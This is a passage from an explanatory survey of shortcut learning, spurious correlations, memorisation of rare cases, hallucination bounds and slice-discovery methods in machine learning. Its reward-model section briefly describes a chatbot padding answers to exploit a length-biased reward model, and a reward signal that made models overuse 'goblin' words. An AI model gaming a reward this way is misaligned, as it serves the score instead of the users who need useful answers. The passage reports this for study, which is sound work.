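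Networks also take shortcuts when the other feature is perfectly clear. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes with it. In one experiment they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made practically no difference. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it predicted the class less accurately than the complex ones.

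In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why models learn a shortcut that is sometimes wrong, in tasks where the core feature always gives the right answer and needs only a straight boundary. They identified two causes, which they call statistical and geometric skews.

The statistical skew appears even in a model with two inputs, the animal's shape and the background. Each input is +1 if it is typical of cows and −1 if it is typical of camels. The model multiplies the inputs by weights *u* and *v*, adds the results and answers "cow" if the total is positive. A photograph's score in favour of the right answer is *u* + *v* if the background agrees with the animal and *u* − *v* if it doesn't. The smallest weights that give every photograph a score of at least 1 are *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, so the ideal classifier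 ignores the background.

Training approaches that classifier very slowly. If the background agrees in a share *p* of cases, a common training loss is

*p* e^−(*u*+*v*) + (1 − *p*) e^−(*u*−*v*)

Starting from zero, the first step raises *v* in proportion to 2*p* − 1, or 0.9 when *p* is 95%, and raises *u* in proportion to 1. The weight *v* levels off when the exceptions pull it down as hard as the other cases push it up, at

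*v* = ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

which is about 1.47. Meanwhile *u* grows only as the logarithm of the training time *t*. The background's relative weight *v*/*u* therefore shrinks roughly as 1.47/ln *t*, and halving it takes about the square of the training time, such as a million steps instead of a thousand. Nagarajan and colleagues prove bounds of this form for all their easy tasks, provided there is no geometric skew.

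To check for the effect in neural networks, researchers made a data set in which the shortcut was uninformative, then duplicated the images where it agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Networks trained on the expanded data set relied more on the shortcut, even though the copies added no new images.

The geometric skew arises because a classifier needs larger weights to separate many real examples than to separate a few. The researchers suspect that larger collections contain more odd cases, but they do not prove it. Long training tends towards the smallest weights that separate all the examples. Separating all 1,000 animals by shape takes large weights, but using the background for 950 of them leaves only 50 to separate by shape, which takes smaller weights.

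Let *r* be the size of the weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all cases, using only the core feature. The theorem says that the weight on the shortcut lies between

1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1

If *r* is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers a photograph's score by at least 1.6, which turns a score of 1 into a wrong answer. As *r* approaches 1, the weight approaches zero.

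The theorems cover only linear models, but the researchers saw similar failures in neural networks. When they added a coloured line to small photographs, and the colour was correlated with the class only during training, a network's accuracy on new images fell by about ten percentage points or more. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also found that networks learn a shortcut more easily when its correlation with the label is stronger.

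### Waterbirds

The classic experiments on shortcuts date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly used image classifiers far smaller than current AI systems. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, created Waterbirds, a data set that many later studies used, including the one on GEORGE. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with these numbers in the training set:

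| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water birds | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so there are enough exceptions for a reliable estimate. Average accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, weighted by their shares of the training set.

A ResNet50 network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained further on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on the test set was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. If the worst group was water birds on land, that group made up 1.2% of inputs but about a sixth of the errors. On the blond hair task, which uses celebrity photographs with few blond men, the same procedure gave an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

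### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues tried to fix this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which GEORGE later applied to clusters. Group DRO keeps a weight for each known group. Whenever it draws a training example, it raises the weight of that example's group according to the loss, then adjusts the network more strongly if the group's weight is high.

The method has little to work with if the network fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO with standard settings left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%. It worked much better when the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by penalising large weights. The Waterbirds results were:

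| Average / worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Best settings from a wider search | 97.0% / 63.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |

The penalty made ordinary training worse for the exceptions. The network could no longer memorise them, and getting them wrong hardly affected the average.

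Group DRO requires someone to know the shortcut and label the training examples for it, although the labels can be imperfect. On the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the sex label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO then reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% with ordinary training.

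### When larger models do worse

A larger model can rely more on a shortcut because it has more capacity to memorise the exceptions. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes and gave each group the same total weight in the training loss. On the celebrity photographs, the worst-group error rate was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fitted every training example. Average error nevertheless fell as model size increased on both tasks.

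One explanation is that large models tend to find the solution that needs the least memorising. Suppose the animal's shape is clear in only 900 of the 1,000 cow and camel photographs. A model that relies on shape must memorise the other 100, while one that relies on the background must memorise only the 50 with unusual backgrounds, so a large model tends to use the background. A small model can't memorise either set, and equal weighting of the groups makes errors on the exceptions count heavily, so it does best by using shape.

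This suggests discarding most of the ordinary cases. With 50 ordinary photographs and 50 exceptions, a model that relied on the background would still have to memorise 50 photographs, but one that relied on shape would have to memorise only about ten. When the researchers trained a large network on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the celebrity photographs, its worst-group error rate was 15.1%. Its average error rate was 11.1%, about the same as that of the small network trained on all the data.

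Larger models are not always worse for a minority group. With ordinary training, which does not reweight the groups, worst-group error was high at every model size. In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equally large or when the shortcut was a much noisier signal than the core feature.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier combines the features from earlier layers into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks normally, then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from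 46.9% to 88.3%.

A new last layer can only recombine existing features, so those features must already have contained the information needed to recognise the birds. The researchers confirmed this by testing networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained without any exceptions scored 38.4% on the worst group with normal backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. Its errors came from the weight it gave to the background rather than an inability to tell the birds apart.

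These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which may be where they learned the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the top digit always matched the class in training, accuracy was 0% on images where the two halves indicated different classes. A new classifier using the network's features could still identify the lower half when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the top digit didn't match the class in 1% of the training images, the new classifier could identify the cars and trucks too. Networks therefore sometimes learn features that they don't use in their answers.

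Like group DRO, the method requires someone to know the shortcut and collect cases where the shortcut fails. The method worked much better with new examples than with reused training examples, probably because the network had memorised some of the reused ones.

### Sentence forms as shortcuts in language models

Language models can learn spurious correlations between a sentence's grammatical pattern and its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples that linked pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. Sentences about countries, for instance, always had the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The researchers then tested the models on pairs in their usual pattern and in a pattern from another topic, such as musical genres.

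| Accuracy | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Pattern from another subject | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Usual pattern, words replaced by opposites | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Accuracy roughly halved at every model size when the pattern changed, but hardly changed when the words meant the opposite. However, the sentences were deliberately vague about how X and Y were related, so the pattern was the clearest sign of which fact the researchers wanted. Relying on it was reasonable in training, and some answers counted as wrong may have been sensible responses to an ambiguous sentence.

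Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, using prompt templates from a public training set. GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of short messages, measured on reworded prompts, was 0.69 for familiar templates and 0.36 for unfamiliar ones. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48, while Llama-4-Maverick's was 0.33 for both.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if the model had answered its original wording correctly, and as unfamiliar if it had not. A model would probably do worse on rewordings of prompts it had already failed even if it had learned no shortcut. The researchers also acknowledge not knowing whether GPT-4o or Llama-4-Maverick trained on these templates.

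### Shortcuts in reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If the longer answer is better in 95% of the pairs, a reward model that measures only length will be right 95% of the time on similar pairs. But a chatbot trained to get high scores may start to pad its answers. The training would then cause a distribution shift, because cases where the longer answer is worse would become common.

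*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one chosen feature, and compared their preferences with people's. The mismatch was more than 50% for vagueness and for jargon, but only about 15% for structured formatting. The reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did.

The comparisons used for training can also contain the shortcut. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that the preferred answer in a pair tended to be longer and to score lower on the criteria that mattered for safety.

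Length can also lower an answer's score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer math solutions, even among solutions preferred in their pairs. The paper's method separates features that should affect the score from those that should not, and its average scores barely changed with length (standard deviation 0.03).

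Making a reward score independent of answer length is not always the right goal, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that part of the link between length and reward is genuine, and argues that correcting one bias at a time can redirect training towards other biases.

A flawed reward affected OpenAI's production models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times higher than elsewhere. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI used its coding agent to compare training answers with and without such words. One reward signal had given higher scores to answers that mentioned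 the creatures than to otherwise similar ones. Creature words probably went with the personality's playful style.

The habit also spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions of the creatures rose again in its answers even though it never had the "Nerdy" setting.

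### Scale and broad pretraining

Pretraining on a broad collection of images can greatly reduce reliance on a particular shortcut. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports worst-group accuracies of about 89% on Waterbirds for two models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. These models had no special training for the worst group, yet they came close to the 91.4% from group DRO. But many other models in the study scored around 20%, and among those, higher average accuracy did not go with higher worst-group accuracy.

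More recent tests suggest that shortcuts remain common in much larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns from realistic questions about images and tested 15 large models that handle both images and text. Even the strongest models often relied on these patterns. Further training on artificial examples helped the models avoid shortcuts more generally, including ones they had not seen, but it lowered their overall performance.

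Broad pretraining probably helps by supplying better features and by showing the model objects in many settings, which weakens any one correlation. But it doesn't determine which features the model will use after further training on narrower data. The OLMo-2 models had already trained on about three trillion tokens when they learned to rely on sentence patterns, and the 13-billion-parameter model was affected at least as much as the smallest.

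The claim that scale and pretraining remove the problem is therefore too strong, but it is unclear how much of the problem remains in the best current models. The image and sentence-pattern studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models. OpenAI's goblins are more recent, but they were a habit of style, so they are little evidence of how often shortcuts lead such models to wrong answers.

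## Rare cases and the edge of the training data

Exceptions to a shortcut are rare in training, but a model that uses no shortcut can also fail on rare inputs, because it has had few similar examples to learn from. The support of a training distribution is the part of the input space where the distribution puts some probability, and its edge is where training examples become very sparse. Nobody can locate the edge exactly from a finite training set, because a kind of input missing from the set may be impossible or just very rare.

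### Distance to the nearest example

The link between sparse examples and errors is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each new input the answer of the most similar training example. Suppose there are *n* training examples, and their density around the new input is *f*. In *d* dimensions, a ball of radius *r* has a volume of *c r*ᵈ, where *c* depends only on *d*, so it contains about *n f c r*ᵈ examples. The nearest example lies roughly where this number reaches 1, which gives

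*r* ≈ (*c n f*)^(−1/*d*)

If one region is 1,000 times sparser than another, its nearest examples are 1,000^(1/*d*) times as far away, where *d* is the number of dimensions. That is about 32 times as far in two dimensions, twice as far in ten, and only 0.7% farther in a thousand. With many dimensions, the nearest example is far away even in dense regions, and only slightly farther in sparse ones. Halving the distance takes four times as many examples in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

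The learner is more likely to err when a new input is farther from its neighbour in the training data. On a yes-or-no task, it errs when the two have different right answers, and a longer distance leaves more room for the answer to change.

Neural networks can learn rules, such as how to spell or add, that also hold where they had no examples, so they do not just copy the nearest example. The distance between raw inputs is also a poor guide to which examples a network treats as similar, since shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes nearly every pixel value but not the subject. Where no rule applies, though, a network's answer has to come from whatever examples seem most similar. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that deep networks behave partly like nearest-neighbour rules if inputs are compared by the features in the network's last hidden layer.

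### Rare cases and noisy data

Mistakes in the training data reduce accuracy more on rare cases than on common ones. Weiss (1995), in *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, gives an example in which each input has five yes-or-no attributes, written as 1s and 0s. Suppose that 11111 occurs 100 times as often as 01111 and has a different right answer. If each attribute has a 2% chance of being recorded wrongly, about two of every 100 copies of 11111 will turn into 01111. These miscopied inputs outnumber the one genuine 01111, so the learner learns the wrong answer for 01111.

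Weiss tested this with decision trees on an artificial task. The right answer depended on whether the number of 1s was odd or even, so changing any one attribute reversed it. The 32 possible inputs fell into five groups, and each input in the most common group occurred 16 times as often as each input in the rarest.

| Error rate, by how often each input occurs | 16× | 8× | 4× | 2× | 1× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
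| 5% noise in every attribute | 15.5% | 16.7% | 20.3% | 22.9% | 36.0% |
| One attribute missing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 85% |
| Only 125 training examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 26.3% |

With an attribute missing, inputs with opposite answers look identical, and the tree learns the answer of the more common one. The errors in the last row reflect inputs that were absent from the training data. An input that makes up 1/96 of the data has a 27% chance of not appearing among 125 examples, which is close to the error rate on the rarest group. On a second task, where the answer was whichever of 1 or 0 was more common in the input, similar inputs usually had the same answer. The error rate on the rarest group was only 15%, presumably because the tree could sometimes infer the answer for an absent input from similar ones.

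Rare inputs sometimes had little effect on the overall error rate. With 5% noise in both the training and test data, the error rate was 21.1% with rare inputs and 20.1% when all 32 inputs were equally common. Most of those errors came from noise in the test inputs, which learning could not undo. When only the training data were noisy, the error rate was 6.3% with rare inputs and zero without them. Wrong labels did much less harm than wrong attributes, and mattered only when at least 30% of the labels were wrong. But each rare input appeared about ten times in that training set, so most of its labels were usually right.

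Noise also makes ordinary cases look like rare ones. Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, trained decision trees on positions from a chess endgame. Before they added noise, the smaller leaves covered 5% of the examples and half of the errors. When they made 10% of the labels wrong, leaves of size up to 100 covered three times as many examples as before. With 30% of the labels wrong, leaves of size up to 30 covered about half the errors but also nearly half the examples, so errors were no longer concentrated there. A small leaf may therefore represent a real exception or a few mislabeled examples, and there is little evidence to tell which.

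### Why a learner has to memorise

Feldman argues that a learner with only one example of a rare case should usually trust that example. A model has memorised an example's label if it gets the example right after training on it but would probably have got it wrong otherwise.

In Feldman's theory, each class contains many subpopulations, such as a species of bird seen from a certain angle. Their frequencies have a long tail, meaning a few are common and many are rare. The learner cannot predict the right answer for a subpopulation until it has seen an example. In a training set of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/*n*, memorising its example will help with future inputs. If it is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish these two cases, so the learner does best by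 memorising all the examples that appear once.

The theorem puts a price on each example missed:

expected error rate ≥ best possible error rate + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in training. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only example from their subpopulation, and τ is 0.47/50,000. A learner that ignored these examples and guessed among ten classes would get about 7,650 of the 8,500 subpopulations wrong. At an average frequency of τ each, those errors add about 7 percentage points to a best possible error rate of 15%.

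Results from privacy research fit this account. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence a model, which prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 92.8% with ordinary training to 82.7% with private training, while accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 99.2% to 98%. However, private training adds noise, which may also lower accuracy in other ways.

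The theory depends on rare subpopulations whose answers the learner cannot work out from the rest of the data. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such proofs apply to more typical data sets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle new inputs, in which case ignoring those examples would do more harm.

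### Estimating how much is missing

Even the best learner in Feldman's example is wrong 15% of the time, because some subpopulations never appear in its training set. Their total probability is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of work by Alan Turing, gives its approximate size:

missing mass ≈ (number of items seen exactly once) / (number of draws)

If 20,000 items turn up exactly once in 100,000 draws, about 20% of the next draws will be items that have not appeared before. This is because each of those 20,000 items was drawn only once, so 20% of the 100,000 draws would have been new if they had come last.

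The estimate also explains Feldman's 15%. Since 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, about 17% of new inputs come from subpopulations the learner has never seen. If it guesses among ten classes, it gets nine tenths of those wrong, or about 15% of all inputs.

The estimate assumes that every draw comes independently from the same distribution. It gives the total probability of unseen items but does not identify them, so a developer could know that a fifth of future inputs will be new without knowing which ones.

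### False statements and facts seen once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models make. Its result concerns base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. If the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, the model cannot work it out. But text about birthdays usually gives a date, so a model that imitates such text will give one too, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

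The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, apart from small corrections. Nothing can reliably classify statements about birthdays that it has never seen, so a base model must get many of them wrong. For facts of this kind, with a probability of at least 99%,

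error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*N* is the number of training examples, and *s*, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by *N*. *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to its more likely answers with how often those answers occur in the training distribution.

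Kalai and colleagues illustrate the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The formula's lower limit is weaker than this and depends on the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples, the third term is 0.33, which is larger than the singleton rate of 0.20, so the formula gives no lower limit. With 100 million, the term is about 0.015, and the limit is 18% minus δ. The singleton rate is also a share of training examples, not of people. If 200 people's birthdays appear once and 800 people's appear ten times each, 20% of the people are singletons, but *s* is 200/8,200, or 2.4%.

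The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to write each answer, and that users ask each question as often as it occurs in training. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be even higher when these assumptions fail.

A more important assumption is that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others. Many unseen statements don't fit this assumption, since a model that has never seen the sum 17 + 38 can still learn to add. The limit therefore applies only to facts that follow no pattern, and other errors need another explanation. Titles of books and articles usually appear in several places, so few should be singletons, yet models have often invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this case in the later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and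 suggest that networks may store such details poorly.

The limit also does not apply to a model that declines to answer when it lacks the information. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, so δ would be large. However, poor calibration does not guarantee that a model avoids hallucination. The theorem builds on an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that under that paper's assumptions, a model that ever goes beyond the statements in its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. One of those assumptions is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

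Chatbots can give far fewer wrong answers by declining to answer some questions. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers were inconsistent. According to the published scores, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of questions, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A test that counts only right answers would rank the more cautious version lower, which is how Kalai and colleagues explain why chatbots still guess.

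In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between singletons and false statements on small models. They trained bigram models, which choose each word using only the one before it, on lists of facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half the slope the theorem would give for a calibrated model, but these models became less calibrated as singletons increased.

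Miao and Kearns then trained language models on invented biographies and repeated a few of the training examples many times. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40%. In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased false statements, while repetition at the start cut them by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns think the repetition worked by making models more likely to state facts they had learned well. The repetition did not make T5-Small noticeably better at recalling facts when asked.

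### How often a fact appears in training

Studies of full-sized language models cover facts of all frequencies, not only those seen once. In the best-known early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

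Questions about rare facts could be harder to answer, so Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered questions with the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents before the removal, which suggests that the documents themselves had improved accuracy.

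BLOOM-176B made errors more often on rare facts, but it also missed many questions about facts covered by 10,000 documents. The benchmark had few questions about very rare facts. Most of its questions were about facts covered by 100 to 100,000 documents, so the model's average accuracy was a poor guide to how it would do on obscure subjects.

Recent work also finds that models are less accurate on rarer facts. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models with public training data. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. A smaller version, d20, did not show this, perhaps because it could memorise so little. Giving the models a relevant text to read did not completely remove the effect of frequency. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports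 that performance falls non-linearly as facts become rarer.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that larger models know more rare facts but still know them less well than common ones. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that models might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. They extrapolated from a trend in the size of 2022 models and did not account for other improvements, including web search.

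Some comparisons overstate the effect of frequency. *LUMOS* (2026) searched the whole training mix of OLMo 2 and could identify names that occur exactly once. But for some of its questions about events after the model's release, it kept only those that three models got wrong on all 11 tries. Any gap in error rates between those questions and questions about familiar facts partly reflects that choice.

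Users of commercial models cannot count training documents, because developers rarely disclose their data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rare knowledge. It used a public collection of text in place of the models' own training data, and warns that the two may differ. A public collection is probably still a fair guide to which facts are rare. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts from five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97.

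Frequency is harder to use as a test on a new question, because the best measure counts documents that mention both the subject and the answer, and the user doesn't yet know the answer. Across all questions, accuracy also correlated with the number of documents that mentioned the subject, which a user could check. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the subject's own frequency did not predict accuracy. A user can easily see that a question about a famous person's obscure cousin is risky, but it is harder to see the risk in a question about an obscure fact about the famous person.

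### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Developers often build a model's vocabulary of tokens from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens may rarely appear in training. The most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in some of OpenAI's older vocabularies. Models behaved strangely when a prompt contained it, and often could not repeat it.

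Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens automatically. A model represents each token as a list of numbers set during training. If a token hardly ever occurs in the training data, there is little information about what its numbers should be, and they tend to look unusual. Land and Bartolo used this to pick out suspicious tokens, then prompted the models to repeat them. The tokens that the models failed to repeat typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

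These tokens are an unusually clear example of an identifiable region, because a simple program can check any input against a list of them. They add almost nothing to the overall error rate, since ordinary text rarely contains them, but anyone who knows about them can type one.

### Is every new input outside the training data?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie in the convex hull of the training points, the set of all their weighted averages. They count only points in this hull as inside the training data, so their argument challenges the idea that models succeed by staying inside it.

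A short geometrical argument shows why. Suppose all the data lie in a ball of radius 1. Every point in the convex hull must also lie in one of the smaller balls whose diameter runs from the centre of the large ball to a training point. Each small ball has a radius of at most ½, so it fills at most 1/2ᵈ of the large one. The hull of *N* training points therefore fills at most

*N*/2ᵈ

of the large ball. With a billion training points in 100 dimensions, that is less than one part in 10²¹. A photograph has thousands of pixel values or more, so practically every new photograph lies outside the hull.

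The convex hull is a poor way to define the edge of the training data. Image classifiers are right about most new photographs even when those photographs lie outside the hull, so being outside it cannot be what separates their errors from their successes. The hull also poorly describes where the examples are. If the training points form a ring, the hull includes the empty middle and excludes points just beyond the ring that are very close to a training example. Support, as used here, depends on how densely examples surround a point, which can vary greatly even when every new point lies outside the hull.

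Density still depends on a sensible measure of similarity, which learned features can provide. Two photographs of the same species of bird in different light may differ in nearly every pixel but have similar features. Balestriero and colleagues found that test points still mostly lay outside the hull even with as few as 30 learned features. Feldman's argument is compatible with this because it requires only that a model's answer on one example of a subpopulation tends to agree with its answers on the others. Feldman adds that these subpopulations depend on the learner's features and need not match any human category, so an input may be rare for one model and ordinary for another.

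The evidence on facts and tokens does not depend on geometry at all, because it comes from counting how often something occurs.

Learned features are also limited by the training data they come from. If a kind of input was rare or absent in that data, the network may never have learned the features that set it apart, and may treat it as familiar. For example, the networks trained on stacked images without exceptions to the shortcut had no usable features for telling cars from trucks. An input whose features are far from those of every training example is suspect, but an input can have features that look ordinary and still be unlike anything in the training data.

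## Slice discovery and the problem of false findings

Slice discovery programs search a set of test cases with known answers for groups, called slices, on which a trained model's error rate is unusually high. Nobody has to list the groups in advance. Most of these programs compare inputs by learned features, so they can miss failures on inputs whose features look ordinary. They can also report groups on which the model did badly only by chance, and readers may misjudge what the cases in a group have in common.

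### Domino

Domino, the program that found the car interiors and vintage trucks in an earlier example, works in three steps. First, it uses CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers. CLIP gives similar numbers to a photograph and a phrase that fits it, so images and words can be compared.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the images as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster *j* has a typical position and spread among the image features *z*, its own mix of correct labels *y*, and its own mix of model predictions *ŷ*. The program adjusts the clusters to maximise

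Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) [P(*y*ᵢ | *j*) P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)]^γ

If γ is zero, the clustering depends only on the images' appearance. A larger γ favours clusters whose members share the same kind of mistake, such as trucks that the model classified as cars, even if the images look less alike.

In the third step, Domino averages the features of the images in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the difference. The subtraction is meant to produce a phrase like "vintage" instead of "car".

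To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings, each with a data set, a model and at least one slice on which the model did badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted the slices by making a subgroup rare (1% to 10% of its class), by correlating the right answer with another feature, or by mislabelling 1% to 30% of a subgroup. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it gave was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of the mislabelled ones.

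A trained model can have weak slices besides the planted one, so some of the misses may not be failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore included simulated models whose other errors fell at random.

On the correlation slices in photographs, simply sorting the images by their correct label and the model's answer worked better than Domino's clustering. This makes sense if a shortcut causes most errors of one type. When a model uses the sky to detect birds, for example, most of its false alarms will be pictures of sky without birds.

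### Spotlight

d’Eon, d’Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search for one bad area at a time instead of dividing up the whole test set. They use the features in the model's last hidden layer, where similar inputs tend to lie close together. A test case with features *x*ᵢ gets the weight

*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the spotlight and τ controls how narrow it is. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to zero at a distance of 1/√τ. The program moves the centre and changes the width to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum size. Without that minimum, the spotlight could shrink to the single worst case. To find further areas, the program reduces the losses inside the first one and searches again.

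The user has to choose the minimum size of a spotlight. Spotlights with about 0.1% of the data were too selective to have a recognisable theme, and those with about 10% included too many cases that the model handled well. d'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

One of their tests used a model that classified product reviews as positive or negative. The first spotlight contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. The reviews with the highest individual losses were nearly all mislabelled, so reading the worst errors one by one would have revealed little about the model. In the test on chest X-rays, the researchers had no training in radiology, so they could not judge whether some of the spotlights were meaningful.

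They also planted errors in a set of 3,000 photographs by scrambling the labels of one of the 60 kinds of object. Over 600 runs, Spotlight's F1 score was typically around 0.7. F1 combines the share of the images Spotlight selected that belonged to the planted group with the share of that group it found.

### InfEmbed

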